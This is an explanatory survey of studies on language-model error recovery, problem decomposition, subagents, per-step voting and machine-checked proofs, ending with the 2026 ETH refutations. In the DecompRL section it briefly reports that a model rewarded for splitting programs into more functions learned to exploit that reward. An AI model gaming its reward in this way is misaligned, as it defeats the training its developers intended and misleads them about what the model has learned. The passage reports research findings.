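Most models nearly always recovered from a wrong step inserted into their reasoning. On logic problems with the wrong step placed 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B got 99.8% of answers right, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output got 94.2%, and the smallest model got 63.4%. With five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning, those scores fell to 99.1%, 84.9% and 45.6% respectively.

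Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the chain. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued the smallest model's chains. The smallest model recovered on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's chains, little better than its 65.3% on its own chains.

The models often reacted to an insertion with a phrase such as "Wait, no". In undisturbed chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. That share rose sharply after most of the changes, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording instead removed most of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style and usually stopped sooner. It also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although a check found that 92–98% of the reworded chains kept the original reasoning.

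von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt plays a central role in recovery. The evidence for this is mixed, since doubt was only slightly more common in chains that ended correctly. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised the recovery rate by less than one percentage point. It helped far more after unrelated reasoning inserted early in the chain, where the gain was 20.5 points.

Early changes did more harm than late ones, although they left more room for recovery. By late in a chain, a reasoning model has often already reached the answer, so a wrong step contradicts a result earlier in the chain. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), however, reports more harm from late errors in the short solutions of GSM8K. Replacing an arithmetic operator, such as a plus sign, cut accuracy by 80.8% when the change was in the last step and by 69.7% when it was in an earlier one. An error in the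 last step of a short solution leaves almost no text in which to correct it.

The high recovery rates probably overstate how well the models would do on harder problems, because the researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved. Such tests also provide little evidence about the strongest models, since outsiders can't edit an unfinished answer from most closed models and have the model continue it.

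### Five faults in a partial solution

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested larger models by giving them the beginning of a solution and asking them to finish it. They used 100 GSM8K problems for each of five faults. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a sound beginning:

| Fault | Ministral 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | Average of 13 models |
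|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic, such as 9 × 4 = 15 | −58 | −35 | −7 | −18.0 |
| A change of units, such as minutes to seconds | −33 | −7 | −8 | −8.6 |
| A remark that the problem's author believes a false equation | −7 | −17 | 0 | −2.8 |
| Missing steps | −15 | −3 | 0 | −2.2 |
| Superfluous steps | −6 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

Given the false sum 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. On a similar problem, Gemini 3 Flash called the wrong number a typo and recalculated it. Wrong arithmetic did not reduce the accuracy of either Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

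Size helped most with arithmetic faults. For each tenfold increase in parameters, models kept about 19 percentage points more of their normal accuracy, compared with 6.5 points for changes of units and about 3 or less for the other faults. These estimates are rough because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the closed models. The losses from changes of units are also uncertain, since many questions don't specify a unit and the converted figures were mathematically correct.

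### Why are a model's own mistakes harder to catch?

In *Fragile Thoughts*, the faulty work came from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether the source of an error affects whether a model corrects it, by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. A model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when a user wrote it, but not when it appeared as the model's own answer.

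Tsui measures this blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot, meaning the relative drop in accuracy when an error is the model's own instead of the user's, averaged 64.5%. A model that reached the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error would do so about 21% of the time after its own. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could usually correct the error but didn't start to without a prompt.

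Training data is a likely explanation for the blind spot. In most of the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 in one set and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%.

But these errors were inserted. When Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. A model that makes a mistake because it lacks knowledge will probably also lack the knowledge to see what is wrong.

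Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a similar gap when they tried to teach models to correct mistakes. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training examples contained artificial errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The models learned to spot these errors but often missed errors made by a copy of the same model trained only on correct examples. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the copy's. On multiplication, its recognition rate fell less, from 100% to 78%, but the share of errors it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. In a quarter of cases it repeated the original mistake.

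The artificial errors in multiplication were realistic. In more than 95% of cases, 10,000 artificial errors generated for a given step included the exact mistake the copy had made. Wu and colleagues conclude that the context makes the difference. An artificial error can occur at any step, while a model's own errors occur where the context makes it likely to produce the wrong step. This may explain why reinforcement learning has worked better, since it trains a model on its own attempts, including their mistakes.

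### Noticing an error and fixing it

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) separates these two abilities in four open models that had no reasoning training. The models solved maths problems and stated their confidence after every step. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%.

Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the wrong step with 10%. The models corrected themselves 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when the figure was 95%. The same change after a correct step made them abandon sound reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 points.

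In the two-state model, indiscriminate doubt raises both the repair rate r and the error rate e. The long-run share of correct chains depends only on the ratio of r to e, so if doubt doubled r from 0.2 to 0.4 but tripled e from 0.01 to 0.03, that share would fall from 95% to 93%. Doubt helps if it comes mostly after real errors, but there was almost no sign that these models could locate them.

### What has changed since 2023?

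Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Reasoning models have since become much better at finding errors in text they are given. In a test called BIG-Bench Mistake, a model has to find the first wrong step in a chain. These are the success rates that von Recum and colleagues report for two models with reasoning training (o3 and Qwen3 Thinking) and two without:

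| Task | GPT-4 | o3 | Qwen3 30B Instruct | Qwen3 30B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing brackets | 17.1% | 88.7% | 15.2% | 38.1% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 82.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 91.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 92.0% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 64.3% | 2.8% | 50.8% |

GPT-4 and o3 differ in many ways besides reasoning training. The two Qwen3 models are more similar to each other, and the gain from one to the other is large on three tasks but negligible on arithmetic and tracking.

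Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that models without reasoning training could also recover from inserted errors. They suggest that the training amplifies an existing ability. That fits Tsui's result with "Wait".

Real mistakes in long chains were much harder to find, at least in early 2025. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DeltaBench, a test built from 1,236 chains by R1, QwQ and a Gemini model, in which people marked the faulty sections. The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, and only about 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. The reasoning model o1-preview found 28%. R1 scored 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models.

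He et al. found that about 68% of the points where a model stopped to reconsider did not lead to a right answer. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because they selected chains likely to contain errors. Newer models may also do much better on this test.

### Which mistakes survive?

Models find calculation errors most easily and strategy errors least easily, according to He and colleagues. DeepSeek's V3, for example, scored 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors, on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. In maths, misunderstandings were about as common as calculation errors, at 15.7% of all errors compared with 15.4%.

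A model can catch a wrong sum by redoing it, but a misread question may not produce any contradiction. In one of Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples, someone does 30 squats and adds 5 more each day. After a distracting remark, a small Mistral model raised the daily increase itself by 5 each day and got 35, 45 and 60 instead of 35, 40 and 45. Every sum was correct, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake. The insertion studies don't report a separate repair rate for misread questions, so the evidence that models rarely fix them is mostly indirect.

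Even a wrong number can go uncorrected if it fits the text around it. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models continue from a nearly complete solution to a competition problem. When the researchers changed the answer within that solution by 1 or 10, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output fell from 94.8% to 28.5%. The same model had recovered from a single wrong step on 94.2% of attempts in von Recum and colleagues' logic test. The competition problems were harder, but the model probably also had less reason to start again when given a polished solution.

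Agents can fail to act on evidence of an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude analyze 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A repair rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the sample excluded runs in which agents repaired their mistakes and succeeded.

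In one run, an agent that needed to contact a colleague called Alex Turner renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier point would not have restored the account name. Wang and colleagues judge that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

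## Is it better to give each sub-problem to a separate call?

Separate calls work best when the sub-problems don't depend on one another and their answers are short and easy to combine. Each call starts with a clean context and can run at the same time as the others, but it has only the information in its prompt. When every step depends on the one before, the overhead of passing information between calls can outweigh the benefit of separating them. If the first call divides the problem badly, all the other calls have to work with that split.

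### The same search in one chain and in three calls

In one version of the Countdown game, the player has to make 27 from 22, 26, 31 and 53, using each number exactly once. One solution starts with 53 − 31 = 22, then uses 22 / 22 = 1 and 26 + 1 = 27. Starting with 53 − 26 = 27 reaches the target immediately but leaves 22 and 31 unused.

A model with a single chain of thought might explore the first start fully before trying the second, and all its failed attempts stay in its context. With separate calls, a parent can give each start to a child. One child gets 27, 22 and 31 and finds no solution, while the other gets 22, 22 and 26 and returns the solution. The failed attempts never enter the parent's context, which keeps it short, but the parent also misses anything useful in the first child's attempts.

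The four numbers are an example from Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, who trained a small model to search like this:

1. The parent writes as usual until it produces a "spawn" command with a list of messages, one for each child.
2. The children, which are copies of the same model, run at the same time. Each sees only its own message.
3. A child finishes with a "join" command. It returns its solution if it found one and otherwise returns no solution.
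4. The parent continues from its own earlier text and the returned messages.

The model learned to branch first by imitating searches generated by a program, and then through reinforcement learning. Unlike the chains in a majority vote, its branches work on different parts of the problem. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) uses the same design.

After reinforcement learning, the branching model solved 83.4% of problems, compared with 60.0% for a model trained to search in one chain. Both had a context of only 4,096 tokens, so the single chain often ran out of room. That limit would matter less in a current model. But the branching model also beat a vote among seven single chains. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 80.1% with about 20,000 tokens per problem, while the vote solved 66.6%. With fewer than about 4,000 tokens, the branching model did worse than a single chain because it used some of them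 to manage the children.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%, mainly because the model learned to use more computation, not to branch more cleverly. The average number of children rose from 6.1 to 8.2. When Pan and colleagues told the model to use ten children, its accuracy was almost the same before this training (83.2%) as after it (83.3%).

### What is a clean context worth?

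*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs under conditions where neither ran out of context. Small transformers were trained to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model read the whole trace at every step, while the other read only its current sub-problem and passed the answer back to the parent call.

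Both learned from the same solved expressions, with traces of up to 595 tokens. Their accuracy on new expressions depended on how long the trace was compared with that limit:

| Length of trace | Separate contexts | One chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 times the limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2–2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

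The single-chain model could see numbers outside the current sub-problem, and some of them happened to match the right answer in training. Copying such a number is easier to learn than doing the calculation, but it fails when the surrounding text changes. Yang and colleagues prove that a model that reads the whole trace could, with little overhead, imitate the one with separate contexts, so the problem was that it could fit the training examples without learning the right rule. A large reasoning model has trained on far more varied text and may be less prone to such copying.

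### A model that calls itself on parts of its input

A clean context is especially useful when the input is very long. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a program that stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session. The program gives the model only basic facts about the prompt, such as its length and first few words. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it up and send the pieces to new calls, whose results go into more variables. It receives a shortened version of whatever the code prints, then writes more code, and repeats this until it has stored a final answer.

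For example, to count how many of several thousand questions are about places, the model can write a Python loop that sends each question to a separate call for labelling, and then count the labels in Python, so no single call needs to read the whole list.

The recursion depth limits how far this can go. At depth 0, the model can write code but not make calls. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary language model, and at greater depths the calls get Python sessions of their own. These are the scores for GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5 mini for the calls:

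| Task | Input tokens | Direct | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research questions on 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Labelling entries and combining the labels | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries that fit a rule | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

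On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from keeping the input out of the context and searching it with code. Some or all of those inputs were too long for GPT-5 to read directly. Separate calls mattered more on the last two, where the answer depends on nearly every entry and simple code can't judge what an entry means.

The calls also made costs less predictable. At depth 1, the labelling task cost $0.43 on average, three times as much as a direct answer. The typical run cost less than a direct answer, but a few runs went on for a long time without finding an answer. The calls ran one after another in these tests, so the design did not save time by working in parallel.

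More recursion can hurt a more error-prone model. On the repository questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0 at depth 0 and 44.0 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to its frequent syntax errors, which deeper recursion also spreads to the calls. But its score on the research questions rose from 46.0 to 68.7.

The clearest evidence about bad splits comes from tests of GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of sub-problems that depend on one another. The last column shows its scores when the prompt included hints on how to divide the problems:

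| Subject | Direct | Own split | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

When GPT-5.2 had to find its own split, it did much worse on maths and computer science than when it answered directly. With the hints, it did better than when it answered directly. Madhwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that frontier models gain almost nothing from a ready-made split. The results probably differ because their factual questions needed only a few lookups, which a strong model can plan for itself. Python may have contributed as much as the separate calls to the very high scores on logic and chess, since a program can follow the rules of a puzzle exactly.

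### Mixing and matching parts of a program

Separate calls also make it possible to reuse good parts from different attempts. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) applies this to competitive programming. A model first writes a plan that names the functions a program needs and describes what each should do. Separate calls then write several versions of each function, seeing the plan but not one another's code. An ordinary computer then combines the versions in different ways and tests the resulting programs.

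If a program needs n functions and the model writes k versions of each, it writes nk versions in total, which can be combined into kⁿ programs. Three functions with eight versions each take 24 calls, plus one for the plan, and give 8³ = 512 programs. Six functions with eight versions each take 48 calls, plus one for the plan, and give 8⁶ = 262,144 programs.

An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose each version of a function is correct 20% of the time, errors are independent, and any correct versions work together. A complete program with three functions is then correct only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If the model writes eight complete programs, the chance that at least one is correct is

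1 − (1 − 0.008)⁸ ≈ 6%.

If it writes the same 24 functions separately, it only needs at least one correct version of each:

(1 − 0.8⁸)³ ≈ 58%.

It would take about 107 complete programs to reach the same chance. A set of 512 independent programs would include a correct one 98% of the time. The 512 combinations are much less likely to include one, because they all fail if all eight versions of any one function are wrong.

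The measured gains are much smaller. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench programming problems for which at least one program from Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, passed all the tests. The middle column is for reinforcement learning that rewards success in at least one of eight attempts.

| Tokens per problem | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Trained for eight attempts | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|
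| 1,000 | 18% | 15% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 29% | 27% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 31% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 38% | 39% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 41% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 44% | 46% | 48% |

DecompRL is better only when it can use many tokens. On easy problems, it did worse than the model before training. A strong model can often write a short program correctly in one go, and dividing the program into functions only adds places where the parts might not fit together.

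The method also shifts much of the work from writing programs to running them. To get 512 candidate programs for one problem in training, the model wrote about 4,000 tokens instead of 198,000, which cut generation time from 2,100 seconds to 42. But testing the candidates took 11,878 seconds either way, so the total time fell by only 15%. When the work ran in parallel on 8 GPUs and 128 processor threads, DecompRL was 3.6 times as fast. The method needs good tests to tell which of thousands of programs is right.

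Decugis and colleagues also found that the model used fewer functions as training went on, and with only one function there is nothing to recombine. They were able to slow this trend, but when they directly rewarded the model for larger splits, it learned to exploit the reward.

### When does a team do worse than one agent?

Agents have to act as well as write, and their sub-tasks often affect one another. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same maximum number of turns in total, so each team member had fewer. The table shows average success for teams with a coordinator, which divides the task and combines the results:

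| Task | One agent | Team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

In financial analysis, separate agents can study company filings, news and operations, and their findings are useful even if they never see each other's notes. But when the task was crafting items in Minecraft, every team design did worse than a single agent, and agents that worked without communicating did worst, at 17.0%. To make a diorite wall, for example, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall in three turns. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary.

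These results show how much a poor split can hurt performance, but they don't prove that sequential work always needs a single agent. The crafting tasks were very short, and a coordinator that didn't split them would have avoided most of the harm. The explanation also comes partly from reading the agents' work after the scores were known. The paper's measure of how complex and sequential a task is gives almost the same value for finance (0.41) and crafting (0.42).

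Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This is a rough guide at best. On office tasks, single agents scored 62.9%, but teams whose members debated scored 66.4%. On the software and command-line tasks, each combination of model and design attempted only 20 tasks, so small differences there mean little.

They report that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure is an estimate of extra work, based on the tokens in the agents' traces. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

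Teams of agents needed an estimated 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in web development, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. Total token use kept growing as agents were added, including in teams smaller than eight.

### When is it safe to pass on a partial result?

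If a calculation fails at its last step, retrying only that step avoids repeating the earlier ones. But if an earlier result looks right and is wrong, every later attempt will build on the error. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a procedure that checks the result of each step, retries the step if the result fails, and keeps the first result that passes.

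Let ρ be the chance that the check rejects an attempt, R the maximum number of attempts per step, and α the share of accepted results that are wrong. If these values hold at every step, the chance that all N steps end with a correct result is at least

[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

The first factor covers the risk of running out of attempts, and the second the risk of keeping a wrong result. More attempts reduce only the first risk. Suppose there are 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and each step allows up to 12 attempts. If 1 in 5,000 accepted results is wrong, the bound is about 96%. If 1 in 100 is wrong, the bound drops to 36%, and unlimited attempts would raise it only to 37%. A 95% guarantee over 100 steps requires that fewer than about 1 in 1,950 accepted results be wrong.

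This guarantee is for the worst case, in which no later step repairs an earlier error. It also assumes that a correct result contains everything the next step needs. Passing on only the answer may leave out an assumption, and passing on the full reasoning may include a mistake that the check didn't cover.

Their experiments don't settle whether it is better to pass on only the answer or the reasoning as well. Models were given pairs of maths problems and scored on the second. Four models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output averaged 36.2% with no information about the first problem, 57.2% with its answer, and 58.3% with its answer and reasoning. But the second problem didn't depend on the first, so the models didn't need that answer. The prompts also contained different instructions, which may explain much of the gap.

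### Can many short chains replace a long one?

Some problems need a long series of steps, and running many short chains in parallel doesn't help. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with a starting point and two possible destinations, only one of which is connected to the start. In one kind of network, the route passes through d junctions. Two paths lead from each junction to the next, one of length l and one of length 2l, and nothing at the junction shows which is shorter.

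A chain that chooses at random takes about 1.5ld steps on average. The paper proves that a chain allowed somewhat more than 2ld steps almost always succeeds, while one limited to somewhat less than 1.5ld does little better than guessing. The number of short chains needed for a reliable vote therefore grows exponentially with d. The proof assumes that a chain can explore the network only from points it has already reached, which is plausible for a transformer but unproven.

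They also trained small transformers on networks with dead ends. With five junctions, the chance of guessing the shortest route is 1 in 768. A model that had learned to write only shortest routes succeeded at about that rate, so it would need roughly 1,770 attempts for a 90% chance of finding the route. A model that had learned to write out a full search, including wrong turns, solved the task perfectly with one chain of thought.

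Each short chain in these tests attempted the whole problem separately, without using progress from the others. A series of short calls could follow the entire route if each started where the previous one stopped. The result therefore counts against relying on independent attempts, but not against dividing a long problem among calls that build on one another.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model answered the same maths question several times, choosing the shortest chain raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over choosing one at random. This doesn't contradict the results on the network problems, because the chains ended for different reasons. In the maths tests, the models decided for themselves when to stop, and an unusually long chain can be a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. In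 the network problems, the limit stopped the chains before they could finish.

### Subagents in current products

Some products now divide work among subagents automatically. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, has a setting called Ultra that uses four subagents. Raschka describes Ultra as having a similar effort level to the Max setting and using subagents to speed up the work. He expected the two settings to score similarly, but no benchmark results for Ultra were available at the time.

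Four subagents can make a task four times as fast only if all of it can run in parallel. If a task takes an hour and 40 minutes of that can be shared equally, four subagents reduce the total to 30 minutes, plus the time they need to coordinate. Adding more subagents can't reduce the total below the 20 minutes of work that can't be shared.

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, also offers subagents with their own contexts. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can hand out only a few sub-tasks at a time if it writes out each assignment in words. A recursive language model can write a short loop that starts thousands of calls. This difference matters most for tasks like their search for pairs of entries, where 2025 versions of Claude Code and a similar agent, OpenCode, scored below 7 even with the input stored in a file.

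## How much reliability does checking each step buy?

A system that checks every step can complete a very long chain if the check rarely accepts a wrong step. In 2025, a small model completed a puzzle of more than a million moves with only a vote to check each move. Proof checkers are stricter than votes, and by late 2026 AI systems had used them in proofs of famous open problems. Models that judge written reasoning are more useful than proof checkers on ordinary tasks but make more mistakes. Even a perfect checker can't establish that the statement it checks is the one people meant.

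### A vote on every move

The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that wrote out all the moves in one answer had failed at about eight disks. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, described a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk puzzle without a single wrong move. It works as follows:

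1. Each call makes one move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt.
2. The system asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other.
3. It discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.

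Suppose that each reply is right with probability p, that replies are independent, and that all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The formula follows from the odds. Votes for and against an answer cancel out, and the winner always finishes k votes ahead, so the odds that it is right are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. With p = 0.99, they are 99 to 1 for a lead of one vote, 9,801 to 1 for two and 970,299 to 1 for three. Even the last of these is not enough for a million moves, because the system has to win every vote:

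| Lead required (k) | All moves right, p = 0.99 | All moves right, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote divides the risk per move by about 99 in the first column and 999 in the second. The lead needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so long tasks take little more computation per move than short ones.

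Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. Its error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000 moves, and they set k to 3. Each move needed at least three replies, so the run took more than three million calls. By their estimate, the other closed models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more. Even a reasoning model that never made a mistake would have cost more because of its higher price per call.

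The error rate in MAKER stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, but in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, accuracy fell as the run went on. This is probably in large part because no call in MAKER includes a long history or the mistakes in it.

### When does voting fail?

Voting removes random errors but not errors that the model tends to repeat. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time at some position, more votes make the result worse: the right answer wins only 23% of votes with k = 3 and 2% with k = 10. One such position among the million would probably ruin the run.

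In two separate runs on the same 10,000 random positions, no position produced an error both times. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors, so this result rules out a large overlap but is weak evidence against rare bad positions, and the full run did contain some. If errors had been independent, only one or two moves should have drawn wrong replies in both of the first two votes. The number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding suspicious replies removed some of the repeated errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

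In MAKER, the researchers also avoided the hardest part of decomposition by supplying the strategy and fixing the size of a step in advance. Wu and colleagues had a reason to limit the number of steps, because a model might choose the wrong sub-question. That risk was almost absent here, so splitting the task as finely as possible had little downside. Larger steps would have cost much more, since two replies count as the same vote only if they match exactly. With p = 0.99 and the same k, the formulas in the paper imply that calls of 100 moves each would cost about 2.7 times as much overall, and calls of 1,000 moves about 23,000 times as much.

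The strategy also left exactly one right move at each position. In most work, good answers differ in wording or approach, so counting only exact matches would divide the votes among them. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test a more general version, in which some agents propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. Multiplication has a known procedure too, so this is only a small step towards problems that nobody knows how to split.

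### Lemmas that a program can check

Voting works only if the model is right more often than it is wrong, but an exact checker can identify a single correct attempt even when most attempts fail.

Mathematics has such checkers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or models write proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the rules. A long proof usually rests on lemmas, which are smaller statements with their own proofs. For example, to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, one can factor it into (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). One lemma states that a product of three neighbouring numbers is divisible by 2, another that it is divisible by 3, and together they give the result. If a model proposed a lemma that the product is always divisible by 4, the kernel would reject any attempted proof, because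 the lemma is false when n = 2 and the product is 6.

In Liu and colleagues' formula for retrying steps, if the checker never accepts a wrong result, the model can fail only by running out of attempts. Suppose a theorem needs 100 lemmas and each attempt to prove a lemma has a 1% chance of success. With up to 1,000 attempts per lemma, the model proves all of them 99.6% of the time, using about 10,000 attempts in total. This assumes that attempts are independent and that no lemma is beyond the model's ability.

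DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) applied this idea to finding proofs. DeepSeek produced training examples for it in four stages:

1. Its general model, V3, outlined a proof in words and translated the outline into Lean as a series of lemmas, with their proofs left blank.
2. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters tried to prove each lemma and could use the earlier lemmas as assumptions.
3. Once Lean had accepted a proof of every lemma, a program joined them into a proof of the whole theorem.
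4. DeepSeek paired the complete proof with V3's reasoning and trained the final model on such pairs.

DeepSeek then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when Lean accepted a proof. At first, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping the lemmas from the outline, since a proof can be valid without them.

The blanks let Lean check that the lemmas imply the theorem before anyone has proved the lemmas, so it can catch errors in combining the parts as well as in solving them. But Lean can't check whether a split makes the theorem easier to prove. A model can propose lemmas that are true but as hard as the theorem, or prove many that don't help prove it.

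The largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 88.9% of the problems in miniF2F, a set drawn largely from school competitions, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. It solved fewer than 50 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a much harder university competition. These results are from spring 2025, and AI systems have since gone far beyond competition problems.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n on-off switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, and under the hypothesis no method could do fundamentally better.

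Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) includes a short statement that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, and that researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The result is strong evidence that long AI reasoning can succeed, but the statement does not describe how the model divided the problem.

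According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote Anthropic's Lean proof, and other instances of the same models reviewed it. Models also compared the theorem in the Lean file with the one in the paper, which Lean can't do because it can't interpret the paper. But copies of one model may misread the theorem in the same way, just as they can cast the same wrong vote in MAKER.

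OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker theorem than its paper. The paper's running time is 2 to the power of O(n log log n / √log n), while the Lean version has (log log n)² in place of log log n. Both exponents grow more slowly than n, so either result refutes the hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. He also calculated that the paper's faster algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The theorem therefore changes what computer scientists can assume, but it doesn't speed up any real computation.

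A checked proof can still be hard to understand. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. About a month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

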